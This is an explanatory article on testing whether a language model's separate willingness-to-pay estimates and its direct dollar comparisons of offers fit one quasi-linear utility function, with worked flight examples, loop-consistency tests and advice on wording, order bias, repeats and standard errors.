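# Do a language model's direct comparisons agree with its separate valuations? Testing prices, choices and scores against one utility function

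## Two ways of asking a model what something is worth

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers also use them to turn a person's loose description of what they want into numbers that other software can use. Economists have asked people what things are worth for decades, and they know that two reasonable ways of asking can produce inconsistent answers. The same can happen when a model answers on someone's behalf.

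A traveller might tell a booking program that they prefer a cheap flight but "would pay somewhat more for a meaningfully shorter trip". This description is one of several that Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) wrote and gave to six models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. Suppose the program finds an eight-hour flight for $300 and a five-hour flight for $380. The description does not settle whether paying $80 to save three hours counts as "somewhat more", so the program passes it to a language model and asks for a judgement.

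### Three questions about the same two flights

The program could ask about one flight at a time, with a question such as "Given this description, what is the most the traveller would pay for the five-hour flight?" This is an item query, and it leaves out the $380. If the model answers $460, the program has a level, which is that flight's position on a scale of dollars. To get a level for the eight-hour flight, the program has to ask again, and the model might answer $350.

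An offer-pair query compares two offers, each an item with its listed price, in one question. For example, Offer A is the eight-hour flight at $300 and Offer B is the five-hour flight at $380. The question is how much B's price would have to change before the traveller no longer cared which one they got. An answer of plus $30 means that B could rise to $410 before it lost its advantage, so B is the better offer. Minus $30 would mean that B has to fall to $350 to match A. The answer is a signed difference, whose sign gives the preferred offer and whose size gives the margin. It doesn't show whether either flight is worth its price. A traveller who would gladly pay for either flight could answer plus $30, and so could one who finds both overpriced and would rather stay at home.

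The third format is the binary choice, in which the model names only the option the traveller would take. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses it for hotel rooms. The prompt states that a user relies on the model for all decisions, describes two rooms, and ends with an instruction to answer only A or B. The answer shows which room the model chose at the given prices, but not whether that room won by one dollar or by two hundred.

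A single-letter answer gives little information about how much a model values each option. In one task from *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), a test of how models book hotels, the options are a three-star hotel near Times Square for $148 a night and a four-star one for $281. GPT-5.4 chose the cheaper room, and Phi-4 Mini, a much smaller model, chose the more expensive one. If price and quality drove the choice, GPT-5.4 valued the better hotel's extras at less than the $133 price difference, but its answer doesn't show how much less.

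To get amounts from binary choices, a researcher has to ask many times at different prices. Reusens and colleagues built 240 pairs of rooms that differed in view, floor, cancellation terms and other features, at prices from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars. They then fitted a statistical model that gives a weight to each feature and to price. Dividing the weight on a harbour view by the weight on price, with an adjustment for units, gives the value of the view in money, which was about HK$116 for GPT-4o and HK$511 for Llama 3.3 70B. These amounts depend on the fitted model as well as the answers, because the fit assumes that a room's value is the sum of separate contributions from its features. An offer-pair query gets an amount in one answer, but it is more demanding for the language model, which has to treat a dollar as worth the same from one answer to the next.

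Economic research on people has a similar division. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) separates choice tasks, where a person picks one of two options, from valuation tasks, where the person states the number that makes two options equally good. In a typical valuation task, the person states what guaranteed sum is worth as much as a 60% chance of $30. Item queries and offer-pair queries are both valuation tasks in this sense, but an item query values each flight alone, against buying nothing, while an offer-pair query compares the two flights directly.

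### Why the answers come in dollars

Willingness to pay is the highest price at which someone would still buy. At that price, the buyer is indifferent between buying and not buying (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*). Willingness to pay, whether known or estimated, belongs to the buyer, while the seller sets the listed price. Our traveller would pay up to $460 for the five-hour flight and the airline charges $380, so buying it leaves them $80 better off by their own valuation. The eight-hour flight is worth $350 to them and costs $300, so it leaves them $50 better off. The five-hour flight is therefore the better offer by $30, which matches the answer supposed above for this pair of offers. The check on a model's consistency uses this subtraction.

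Leaving the price out of the item query matters for the same reason. Willingness to pay is $110 higher for the five-hour flight, and that gap would stay the same if the airline raised the fare to $600. The program therefore has to account for the listed prices before it can recommend a flight.

Price also gives very different things a common scale. Flights differ in hours and airlines, flats in floor space and commuting time, and hotels in stars, and there is no natural rate for converting flight hours into hotel stars. But every offer has a price in the same unit, which economists call a numeraire. Many developers instead ask the model to score each flight from 1 to 10, but nothing outside the model fixes how much one point is worth. Without some further assumption, we can't tell whether scores of 8 and 7 agree with a direct comparison. We can check valuations in dollars against a direct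 comparison because the question itself lists the prices in dollars.

A weakness of the scale is that it treats a dollar as worth the same at every price. Kireyev's results give some reason for caution about this. Of 21 models whose bookings responded to price in the expected direction, ten best fitted a straight line, on which $20 off matters as much at $800 as at $100. Another ten better fitted a curve on which the same percentage discount, rather than the same dollar discount, matters equally at every price, and one fitted both equally well. The models made these choices by default, with no traveller described to them, so the results do not settle how models treat dollars when they estimate for a person.

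### Why one answer is not enough

A language model writes by drawing each next piece of text at random from the likely continuations. The same item query can therefore return $440 on one call and $475 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are; at zero the model takes the most likely continuation nearly every time. Ford and colleagues ran their models at temperature 1 where the provider allowed it. They asked each of their 300 questions 15 times, in separate calls that contained only the traveller's description and the items concerned. This took 4,500 calls per model, and they averaged the answers to each question.

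Averaging repeated answers to a question divides the random scatter by the square root of the number of answers. If the answers have a standard deviation of $30, the average of 15 has a standard error of just under $8, and quadrupling the number of calls would halve that. With binary choices, the average is a share of votes, which is a cruder measure. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) had six models advise a household whether to vote for cleaner rivers at ten levels of annual tax, with ten votes at each level. The paper puts the standard error of a share near one half at about 0.15, so four votes in ten and six votes in ten are hard to tell apart.

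Repeating a question reduces only the random variation in a model's answers. Suppose that the phrase "the most they would pay" raises a model's answer by $40 every time. The average of a thousand calls would be very precise but still $40 above what the other format implies. Such effects can be large. When Alexander and Kling let two of their models reason before naming a maximum tax, instead of replying with only a figure, the amounts rose by factors of 2.8 (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 2.3 (GPT-4o).

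The order of the options can also consistently affect a model's choices. Five of Kireyev's 28 models booked whichever hotel was listed first in at least 88% of tasks. He therefore ran each task in both orders, so that a constant bias towards the first option would cancel out. Even so, we can learn almost nothing from those five models' choices about which hotels they prefer.

### Whose preferences the numbers describe

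Developers have a practical reason to compare the formats, since their programs use answers like these to build a utility function (a rule that gives every option a number, higher for better) and then act on it. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025), for example, a model reads a traveller's wishes and either proposes weights for price and duration or picks winners from small batches of flights. If item queries and offer-pair queries lead to different utility functions, the flight the program picks may depend on which type of query the developer chose. Ford and colleagues found persistent disagreements in all six of their models.

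Other researchers put similar questions to models to learn about the models themselves. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up 500 possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They fitted a utility for each outcome from these binary choices. The fit was better for larger models, which they took as evidence that large models have value systems of their own. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit with an average accuracy of 94.4%. That accuracy is high, but the test used binary choices to predict other binary choices, so it leaves open whether the same models would give amounts that match their choices.

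These two lines of work concern different subjects and are easy to confuse. In the flight case, the model estimates what *the traveller* would pay. If an estate agent's appraisals contradict each other, the agent has a problem with appraising, but the contradiction shows nothing about which house the agent would like to live in. Models are in a weaker position than the agent in one respect because, as Reusens, Goethals and Martens point out, they do not observe what a user wants and have to infer it from the prompt and any accompanying history.

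In practice, a choice made for a user can also reflect the model's own defaults. Reusens and colleagues began their hotel experiment with a prompt that gave no information about the user, so the choices could reflect only those defaults. When they added that the user was a student travelling on as small a budget as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the cheaper room every time. Kireyev sets out to measure the defaults because they decide what gets bought whenever the user leaves something unsaid. On identical two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even a question addressed to the model may not reveal preferences of its own. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) points out that they may be the preferences of a persona, by default the helpful assistant that training has taught the model to play. *AI Revealed Preferences*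 (2026) tries to get closer to the model's own preferences by making 20 models carry out the tasks they choose, so that a choice at least has a consequence.

### Repeatability, agreement and fidelity

Someone who calls a model's valuations "consistent" might mean that the model gives the same answer when asked again. This repeatability is worth little by itself. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of models that judge which of two texts is better, points out that a judge which always picked the first text would get a perfect score for repeatability. Two of the judges tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but favoured one position by a wide margin.

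Repeatable answers in one format may still disagree with answers in another. In the river survey, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in every draw to a tax of $3,000 a year for a household with an income of $75,000. When an earlier round asked for the highest tax worth paying, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. The household in that round had an income of $100,000, which should have raised the maximum, so the difference in income makes the mismatch harder to explain. The two formats could not both be right about what the policy was worth to the household. A habit of voting yes might explain the mismatch, but Alexander and Kling had not yet tried reversing the order of "yes" and "no".

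Fidelity is agreement with what the person described would say. Suppose our traveller would say they would pay at most $400 for the five-hour flight. A model that values the flight at $460 on every call, and makes comparisons that all fit that figure, is repeatable and consistent across formats. But it will recommend the flight at $430, a price the traveller would reject. The two newest models in the river survey, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, may be examples of consistency without fidelity. They passed every test of economic theory that Alexander and Kling could score, yet at the middle income their valuations averaged about four and six times those of the people who took the original survey. However, an average over other households is only a rough guide to any one of them, and people's survey answers are also uncertain.

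Measuring fidelity properly requires the person's own answers. Jovine and colleagues had whoever wrote each description also rank a set of the options by hand, so they could compare the model's picks with that ranking. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so their test can show whether valuations agree but not whether any of them is right. It can still detect a lack of fidelity. If the traveller's preferences fit a single utility function in money, and two formats imply different values for the same pair of flights, then at least one of those values is wrong for the traveller.

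## What one shared utility function requires

Two answers can contradict each other only under some rule that connects them. Ford and colleagues take their rule from a standard economic model, in which the utility of an offer is what the item is worth in money minus its price:

U(x, p) = U(x) − p

Here x is the item, p is its listed price and U(x) is the item's value to the buyer in dollars. Economists call this form quasi-linear because it is linear in money. Each extra dollar of price lowers utility by one dollar, whether the item costs $50 or $5,000. The item values can follow any pattern. Roughgarden (2013) uses the same form of utility for auction bidders in *CS364A*, his lecture notes on algorithmic game theory. A winning bidder gets their valuation minus the price, and a losing bidder gets zero. He calls this "perhaps the simplest natural utility model".

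### What each question should return

Utility has no natural zero. Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome, including buying nothing, does not change how any two of them compare. Ford and colleagues therefore set the utility of buying nothing to zero, so that U(x) is the utility gained by having item x rather than going without it.

Call the answer to an item query v. At that price, buying the item and buying nothing are equally good:

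U(x) − v = 0, so v = U(x)

The answer to an item query should therefore be the item's value. The zero point is part of the researchers' measurement model and doesn't appear in their prompt.

In an offer-pair query, let Offer A be item x at price p and Offer B be item y at price q. Adding the answer, r, to B's price makes the two offers equally good:

U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p

Moving r to one side gives

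r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

This is B's utility minus A's. Buying nothing has dropped out, because both offers involve buying something.

Both formulas contain the same two item values, so the item answers predict the average offer-pair answer. The prediction is B's item answer minus B's listed price, minus the same difference for A. Under one shared utility function, the average offer-pair answer must equal this prediction. Ford and colleagues call this test P2, and any difference between the two numbers is the cross-format residual.

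A second requirement involves only offer-pair queries. If the model compares A with a third offer, M, and then M with B, its answers should be U(M) − U(A) and U(B) − U(M). U(M) cancels when these are added, leaving U(B) − U(A), which should also be the model's answer when it compares A with B directly. The same holds for a chain of any length. The path residual is the direct answer minus the sum along the chain, and the test is called P1.

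The formula also determines how answers should change with prices. If the airline adds $25 to B's fare, the offer-pair answer must fall by exactly $25 and the item answers must not change. Ford and colleagues' hotel set includes the same room at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night. For the $550 offer against the $100 one, the answer must be −$450, however good or bad the room is.

The path residual equals the cross-format residual of the direct comparison minus the sum of the cross-format residuals of the steps. If all the cross-format residuals are zero, the path residual is zero too. The reverse doesn't hold, because offer-pair answers can be consistent with one another and still disagree with the item answers. The path test is useful on its own because it needs no item queries, and Ford and colleagues asked none about some of their intermediate items.

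### A $50 disagreement about two flights

In this invented example, flight x costs $220 and the model's item answers for it average $300. Flight y costs $360 and its item answers average $400. By the item answers, x would leave the traveller $80 better off and y only $40, so they imply a difference of −$40 for y relative to x.

Suppose the direct question about the same two offers returns +$10 on average. The cross-format residual is then 10 − (−40), or $50, which is about 17% of the two offers' mean listed price of $290. A program that relies on the item answers would buy x, while one that relies on the direct answer would buy y.

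The residual doesn't show which answer causes the inconsistency. Valuing y at $450, valuing x at $250, or changing the direct answer to −$40 would each close the gap, as would smaller changes to all three.

A residual of $50 doesn't always change the booking either. It does here because x was ahead by only $40. If the item answer for y had been $300, x would have been ahead by $140. The same residual would then give a direct answer of −$90, and both programs would buy x. Between two nearly equal offers, a residual of a few dollars is enough to reverse the choice.

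### Why every loop has to sum to zero

Suppose a researcher has many answers comparing pairs of offers and wants to give each offer one number, so that every answer equals the difference between the two offers' numbers. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) studies this problem for rankings in general. It treats each alternative as a point and each comparison as a line between two points, labelled with the difference between them. A loop is a series of comparisons that ends at the alternative where it began. If the numbers exist, the differences around any loop must sum to zero, counting rises as positive and falls as negative, because the loop returns to the number it started from.

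Ford and colleagues give a short proof of the converse, that offer-pair answers fit one utility function if all their loops sum to zero. They set one offer's utility to zero and find any other offer's utility by adding up the amounts along a chain of comparisons leading to it. Any two chains to the same offer give the same total, because following one chain and then the other in reverse makes a loop, which sums to zero. Each offer therefore has one utility, and every answer is the difference between two of them. Only the starting number is arbitrary, and the item queries supply it.

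The smallest loop has two steps, from A to B and back. If the model answers that B could cost $30 more when the question starts from A, it should answer that A would have to cost $30 less when the question starts from B.

Jiang and colleagues compare the condition to currency exchange. Changing dollars into euros and then the euros into yen should give as many yen as changing dollars into yen directly. If every currency can be exchanged for every other and no such three-way trade gains or loses money, each currency can have a single price. Exchange rates multiply while offer-pair answers add, so taking logarithms of the rates turns the currency problem into the offer-pair problem.

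This condition is demanding when there are many offers. Ford and colleagues' flight set has 21 offers and so 210 possible pairs. If one utility function describes them all, 20 of the 210 differences determine the other 190. When a researcher has compared every pair, checking every loop of three is enough, because any longer loop can be divided into triangles. When some comparisons are missing, checking triangles isn't enough. Jiang and colleagues draw a set of six alternatives in which every triangle sums to zero but the loop through all six does not. Ford and colleagues ask about selected pairs and test selected loops, so a model that passed could still fail on an untested loop.

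Choices in which the traveller states no amount give a weaker version of the condition. A traveller who takes x at $220 over y at $360 values y at most $140 more than x. If the same traveller takes y when it costs $160 more than x, they value it at least $160 more. No quasi-linear utility function fits both choices. Castillo and Freer (2021) prove in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* that a set of choices fits some quasi-linear utility function exactly when the money bounds around every loop sum to zero or more, a property called cyclical monotonicity. In the example the sum is $140 − $160, or −$20, so the choices violate it. Choices that pass usually leave a range of possible values for each item, whereas an offer-pair answer has to match a difference exactly.

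### A sensible ranking with incoherent amounts

In another set of invented answers about three flights at their listed prices, B beats A by $20, C beats B by $30, and C beats A by $90. The ranking is C, then B, then A, and it is transitive, meaning that no preference runs in a circle. But no single utility function fits all three amounts. If A's utility is zero, B's is 20, and C's is 50 when calculated through B but 90 from the direct comparison with A. The path residual is the difference, $40.

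The ranking would have been the same if the third answer had put C above A by any positive amount, such as $1 or $5,000, but only $50 agrees with the other two answers. Ordinal coherence requires only that the order be consistent, while cardinal coherence also requires the amounts to be.

Cardinal coherence guarantees ordinal coherence, because utilities are numbers and numbers can always be ranked. It also rules out circular preferences. If B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, the three utility differences around the loop are all positive, so they can't sum to zero as a single utility function requires.

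Jiang and colleagues consider comparisons that record only the winner, so each counts as +1 or −1. Three such numbers can never sum to zero. They sum to 3 or −3 if the triple is circular, and to 1 or −1 if it has a consistent order. Binary choices can therefore reveal circular preferences, but a model whose choices are never circular may still give amounts that no utility function fits.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

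If the traveller's true values for flights x and y are $300 and $400, the correct direct answer is −$40. A model that adds $60 to every item valuation reports $360 and $460. After subtracting the listed prices, the two offers are worth $140 and $100, and the difference is still −$40 because the added $60 cancels.

Comparing the two formats can't reveal this error, because one utility function still reproduces every answer, with all its values $60 too high. The model is consistent but lacks fidelity, which matters when the traveller can refuse both flights.

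A constant error in the direct answers doesn't cancel. If the model favours the second offer by $15, whichever offer that is, every cross-format residual is $15 too high. A two-step path contains the error twice and the direct answer contains it once, so the path residual is −$15.

The cross-format test also detects item valuations that are too spread out or too close together. Suppose that the direct answers are right but the model multiplies every item value by a factor k. The residual is

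[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p] − {[kU(y) − q] − [kU(x) − p]} = (1 − k)[U(y) − U(x)]

The listed prices cancel, leaving a residual of (1 − k) times the true difference between the item values. With k at 1.5, the model reports $450 and $600 for the two flights. These item answers imply that y is better by $10, while the direct answer is −$40. The residual is −$50, which is (1 − 1.5) times $100. Two items of equal value would leave no residual at any k, so finding this error requires comparing items that differ in value.

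A single residual isn't enough to distinguish stretched item answers from distorted direct answers, but a large set of residuals might be. If the item answers are stretched, the residual grows with the gap between the item values. If the model multiplies its direct answers by some factor, the residual grows with the gap between the offers after subtracting prices. The path test can't detect this multiplication, because multiplying every amount in a loop by the same factor leaves a zero sum at zero.

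### When a sensible person would fail the test

A residual shows a contradiction only where the quasi-linear rule applies. Ford and colleagues exclude wealth effects, binding budgets and cases with no finite compensation from their model. The derivation also depends on what the questions mean. If any of these premises is false, someone with perfectly orderly preferences can fail the test.

The rule assumes that a dollar matters equally at every price, but for someone with little money, the last hundred dollars usually matter more than the first. Suppose a traveller has $460 in total, and losing half of their remaining money is equally bad for them however much they have. Economists describe this with a logarithm, so having a flight is as good as multiplying the money left over by some factor. If the traveller would pay at most $300 for x, which leaves $160, the factor for x is 460/160, or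 about 2.9. If they would pay at most $400 for y, the factor for y is 460/60, or about 7.7.

At the listed prices, the traveller has $240 left with x and $100 left with y. Multiplying these amounts by the factors gives 690 for x and about 767 for y, so y is the better offer. Adding $10 to y's price leaves $90, which lowers y's figure to 690 and makes the two offers equal. The traveller's three answers are therefore $300, $400 and +$10, the same as in the example with the $50 residual. All three come from one utility function, but it is not quasi-linear.

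This traveller would be spending most of their money on a flight, and the effect shrinks quickly as wealth grows. If they started with $1,000 and gave the same two valuations, the direct answer would be about −$29, a residual of $11. With $10,000, the residual would be less than a dollar. Wealth effects are therefore unlikely to explain large residuals on a $300 flight unless the traveller is nearly broke. They are more plausible for rent, since the three main apartments in Ford and colleagues' set cost $1,400, $2,200 and $3,400 a month, and none of the descriptions gives the tenant's income.

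Castillo and Freer tested how often people's choices fit the quasi-linear form. They gave 65 students 20 menus, and from each the students picked one of ten contracts for copying census tables. Pay ran from $3 for one table to about $27 for ten. The choices of 77% of the students fitted some stable utility function, and 86% of that group also fitted a quasi-linear one. These figures are a little high, because eleven students chose the same number of tables every time, and such choices always fit. Castillo and Freer also cite research on shopping records in which the quasi-linear form failed for individuals but described the average shopper well. For small sums, the form seems a fair approximation to how people choose, but it doesn't seem safe to assume it for any particular person.

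A binding budget causes a different problem. Castillo and Freer's theory allows the money left after a purchase to fall below zero, which they interpret as borrowing. Suppose the traveller values the flights at $300 and $400 but can't spend more than $350. Their item answer for y is then $350 instead of $400, so the item answers imply −$90 for y against x. The direct answer is still −$40, because they can afford y at $320. The $50 residual comes from the spending limit. One of Ford and colleagues' apartment descriptions asks for more space "within a reasonable rental budget", which a model might treat as such a limit.

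An offer-pair query also assumes that some change in price would make the two offers equally good. But if flight y lands after the wedding that the traveller is flying to, they might refuse it even for free. The prompt still requires a single dollar amount, so any number the model gives is arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect it to agree with the item answers.

The item queries need a common alternative as well. "Buying nothing" could mean staying at home, taking a train or booking some other flight, and the prompt doesn't specify which. If the model uses the same alternative for both flights, the alternative's value cancels like any other constant. But if it compares x with staying at home and y with a train journey worth $30 more, the answer for y comes out $30 lower and the residual is $30. The problem is harder to avoid with apartments, since few people looking for a home can choose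 to rent nothing.

Finally, x has to be the same thing in both questions. Only the offer-pair query gives a price, and a price can change what a buyer believes about an item. The model may infer from a price of $1,000 a night that a 2.8-star hotel room has a famous address or a view that the description leaves out. It would then be valuing a better room in the offer-pair query than in the item query. Comparing two flights could have a similar effect by drawing attention to a detail, such as the airline, that mattered little when the model considered one flight alone.

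### No assumption about features

The quasi-linear rule does not restrict how an item's value depends on its features. Ford and colleagues let each item's value be any number, so their 19 flights have 19 separate values for each description of a traveller. Cutting a flight from eight hours to six and a half could add $5 to its value, while cutting it from six and a half hours to five could add $100. The value of a short trip could also depend on the airline.

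This freedom makes a failure harder to explain away. In Reusens and colleagues' additive model of hotel rooms, a poor fit might simply mean that features interact. Feature interactions can't explain a cross-format or path residual, because no set of item values, however irregular, would remove it.

Castillo and Freer's experiment shows how much an extra assumption about the shape of preferences can matter. They also tested whether the students' preferences were convex, which roughly means favouring a mixture over extremes. Among students whose choices fitted some utility function, 82% made choices consistent with convex preferences and 86% with quasi-linear preferences, but only 56% with preferences that were both.

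## Writing the questions and measuring the mismatch

If a model's answers all come from one utility function, the cross-format residual is exactly zero in the long-run averages. But a researcher has only a sample of answers, collected with one wording and one set of settings, and a sample residual is almost never exactly zero. Some of that residual comes from random variation. The procedure can also add to the residual or hide a real inconsistency, so the choices made before querying the model matter as much as the statistical analysis afterwards.

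### Fixing the list of questions

The researcher should write down the items, the prices, the description of the user and every question before seeing any answers. Even if the model is perfectly consistent on 50 pairs of flights, two or three pairs will by chance have 95% intervals that exclude zero. Someone who chose the pairs after seeing the answers could report only those.

Ford and colleagues fixed their prompts, settings, number of repeats and testing thresholds before analysing the full runs, but did not register the plan with an outside body. During pilot runs, they had revised the wording and compared five versions of the offer-pair question. They chose a version whose sign was unambiguous and whose answers were readable as numbers and rarely far outside the range of listed prices. They did not consider the size of the residuals when choosing, and they left the pilot answers out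 of the results. Choosing the version with the smallest residuals would have made the models look more consistent than they are. Excluding wordings that produce answers far outside the price range could have a smaller effect of the same kind, because those wordings probably produce large residuals too.

The list of questions also determines which errors the test can detect. Checking a direct comparison against separate valuations requires an item query for each of the two items. Some pairs should differ a lot in value, because stretched valuations produce no residual when the two items are worth the same. It helps to include a few questions with a known answer, such as a choice between the same flight at two prices.

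One comparison takes three questions, or 45 calls if each question is asked 15 times. Reusing the answers about one item in several comparisons saves calls, but the residuals then share any error in those answers. If chance puts the average for flight x $20 too high, every residual in which x is the first offer will also be $20 too high. So five large residuals that all involve flight x are weaker evidence than five that involve different flights.

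### Wording and signs

An offer-pair answer needs a sign, which is easy to get wrong. In Ford and colleagues' convention, a positive answer means that the second offer could cost more. A model might instead report how much better the first offer is, which reverses the sign. Suppose the consistent answer is +$100 and the model reverses it on one call in five. The average is then $60 and the residual is −$40, even though the model's valuation of the flights never changed. That average looks like a cautious valuation, so the researcher has to look at the individual answers, which would cluster at +$100 and −$100. Asking about the same flight at two prices is a good check, because a reversed sign is then plainly an error.

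Other rewordings can change the amounts even when the meaning stays the same. When Reusens and colleagues rephrased their hotel prompts, the estimates of willingness to pay hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro but varied more for GPT-4o. For Llama 3.3 70B, some rephrasings even gave negative values for features such as the view. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, a software package for giving questionnaires to models, tested whether nine older models' survey answers stayed the same when the questions were paraphrased. The share of fully robust answers ranged from 2% for the smallest Llama model to 66% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Changing the prompt's language can have a far larger effect. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much money models would accept on a user's behalf for an inconvenience such as waiting. Switching from English to another language raised the amount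 in all but two cases, sometimes nearly 100-fold.

A researcher can use several wordings, or use one and limit the conclusion to it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses four versions of each system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a question). Ford and colleagues used one wording for each type of question, so their residuals could be larger or smaller under another wording. But if a company runs one fixed prompt in its product, that prompt is the right one to test.

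### Separate conversations

If the item queries and the offer-pair query are in the same conversation, the model can see its item answers and subtract them to get the direct answer, so a small residual would mainly show that the model can subtract.

An earlier answer can also influence a later one when the two aren't linked by arithmetic. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) placed either "Yes" or "No" in a model's own first turn, then asked a different question about the same subject. For example, the first turn might contain an answer to whether chess is a sport, and the model would then be asked whether chess is mainly a hobby. The two versions differed in a single token (a word or piece of a word). Across 22 open-weight models, that token shifted the odds of a "Yes" to the second question, towards the first answer for some pairs of questions and away from it for others.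 Armstrong studied only questions with two possible answers, so the experiment doesn't show how far an earlier answer would move a dollar amount.

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers to the user's last message in ordinary chats with and without the preceding conversation. An estimated 44.7% differed materially (95% interval 34% to 56%). The last message often depends on what came before, so the share would probably be lower for self-contained questions about prices.

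Asking all the questions in one call saves time and can make the answers more realistic. When Kreutner and colleagues did this with a 16-question survey on Llama 3.3 70B, they needed one call per simulated respondent instead of 16, and the full run took about an hour and a half instead of nearly three and a half. The answers also came about 8% closer to the distribution of real people's answers. Someone who wants realistic survey data might reasonably accept one answer influencing another, but a consistency test needs answers that the model produced separately, as it did in Ford and colleagues' separate calls. Their results apply to programs that ask in the same way, and a booking assistant could be more or less consistent over a long conversation.

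### Which offer comes first

A model may favour an offer because of its position. To measure this, the researcher asks the offer-pair question in both orders. Suppose the model directly values flight y at $10 more than flight x when y comes second, and x at $20 more than y when x comes second. A consistent model's two answers would sum to zero, but these sum to $30, which suggests a bonus of $15 for whichever flight comes second. Taking half the difference between the answers, (10 − 20)/2, removes the bonus and makes y worth $5 less than x. The item answers imply that y is worth $40 less than x, so the correction reduces the residual from $50 to $35.

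*DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting models that judge pairs of texts, proves when a researcher can separate a constant order effect from the items' scores. The comparisons must contain a loop in which the order effects don't cancel. The simplest such loop is a pair shown in both orders. If every pair appears in only one order and no longer loop meets this condition, repeating the comparisons won't separate the order effect from the scores.

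Averaging over both orders can also hide position bias. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a model that always chooses the same position, so its choices average to 50–50, just as they would if it were indifferent. Similarly, if a model answers +$30 for the second offer whatever the offers are, its dollar answers average to zero. Researchers should therefore report the two orders separately before combining them. A model may also favor certain labels, such as A or B, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* replaces these with random letters.

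### Reasoning and length limits

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this can greatly change the amounts they give, as it did in Alexander and Kling's river survey. Providers' reasoning settings aren't comparable. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models ran with reasoning switched on, and their average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen 3.5. A setting also doesn't guarantee that reasoning takes place. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* tested Claude Opus 5 at its maximum effort level on English questions, and visible reasoning appeared on only 21.8% of calls.

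This makes it hard to say why one provider's model is more consistent than another's. It can also affect a comparison within one model. If the model reasons at length about offer pairs but answers item queries immediately, the residual will include the effect of that difference. The researcher should use the same settings for both formats and record how much reasoning each call used, where the provider reports it.

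A limit on response length can cut the model off before it gives a number. In pilot runs with GPT-OSS 120B, Ford and colleagues got a usable number on 67.8% of calls with a limit of 400 tokens, 93.3% with 1,200, and 100% with 2,000. The calls that failed at 400 tokens were unlikely to be a random sample, because the calls that run out of space are those with the most reasoning. They raised the limit to 8,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 because its hidden reasoning counts towards the total.

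### Repeats and unusable answers

The number of repeats should depend on the smallest gap that matters. If the answers to each question have a standard deviation of $30, 15 answers per question determine a cross-format residual to within about $26. Getting to within $10 would take 104 answers per question, or 312 calls for the three questions in one comparison.

A low temperature reduces the scatter but may change what the researcher is measuring. If a model values a flight at $300 on 60% of calls and $400 on the rest, its average answer is $340, but at temperature zero it would nearly always return $300. It makes sense to test at the temperature the finished program will use. Some variation usually remains at low temperatures. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, notes this for a temperature of 0.3. Even at zero, answers can differ because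 the provider's servers process several users' requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation for each request can change depending on which others are in the batch.

Answers to other questions hardly vary between calls. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found that a model gave nearly identical ratings on repeated calls at temperature 1, and a smaller check found the same at temperatures from 0 to 2. The paper warns against treating repeated calls like a sample of people. Fifteen calls about our traveller give 15 readings of one model's estimate, so their spread doesn't measure how much travellers differ.

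The researcher needs to decide in advance how to handle unusable answers, such as refusals, ranges like "$300 to $400" and empty replies. Dropping them is harmless if they are rare and unrelated to the amount. But if the model refuses mainly when it would give an offer a very low value, the remaining answers will overstate its valuation of that offer. Asking again until the model gives a number has the same effect. Ford and colleagues had one unusable answer in 27,000, so the choice of rule made no difference to their results.

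Extreme answers are harder to deal with. Adding one answer of $3,000 to fourteen of $300 raises the average from $300 to $480. The median stays at $300, but the median of a sum or difference generally isn't the sum or difference of the medians, as it is with averages. A model whose averages fit a shared utility function could therefore fail a test based on medians. It is sensible to use the average for the main test and report separately how much the result depends on extreme answers.

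Finally, the researcher should save the raw answers and record the date, the settings and the exact model version, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends. Providers can change a model without changing its name. Ford and colleagues had no permanent version identifier for their six models, so the collection dates, 27 and 28 July 2026, are the best record of which versions they tested.

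### Testing one pair of flights

The earlier example had flight x at $220 and flight y at $360. The item answers averaged $300 and $400, the direct answer averaged +$10, and the residual was $50. If each average comes from 15 answers with a standard deviation of $30, its standard error is 30/√15, or about $7.75.

The residual combines three independent averages. Random errors in an average are equally likely to matter whether the formula adds or subtracts it, so the variances add:

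SE = √(7.75² + 7.75² + 7.75²) ≈ $13.4

The listed prices are fixed and contribute nothing. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of y from the item answers | −$40 | $11.0 | −$61 to −$19 |
| Advantage of y from the direct answer | +$10 | $7.7 | −$5 to $25 |
| Cross-format residual | $50 | $13.4 | $24 to $76 |

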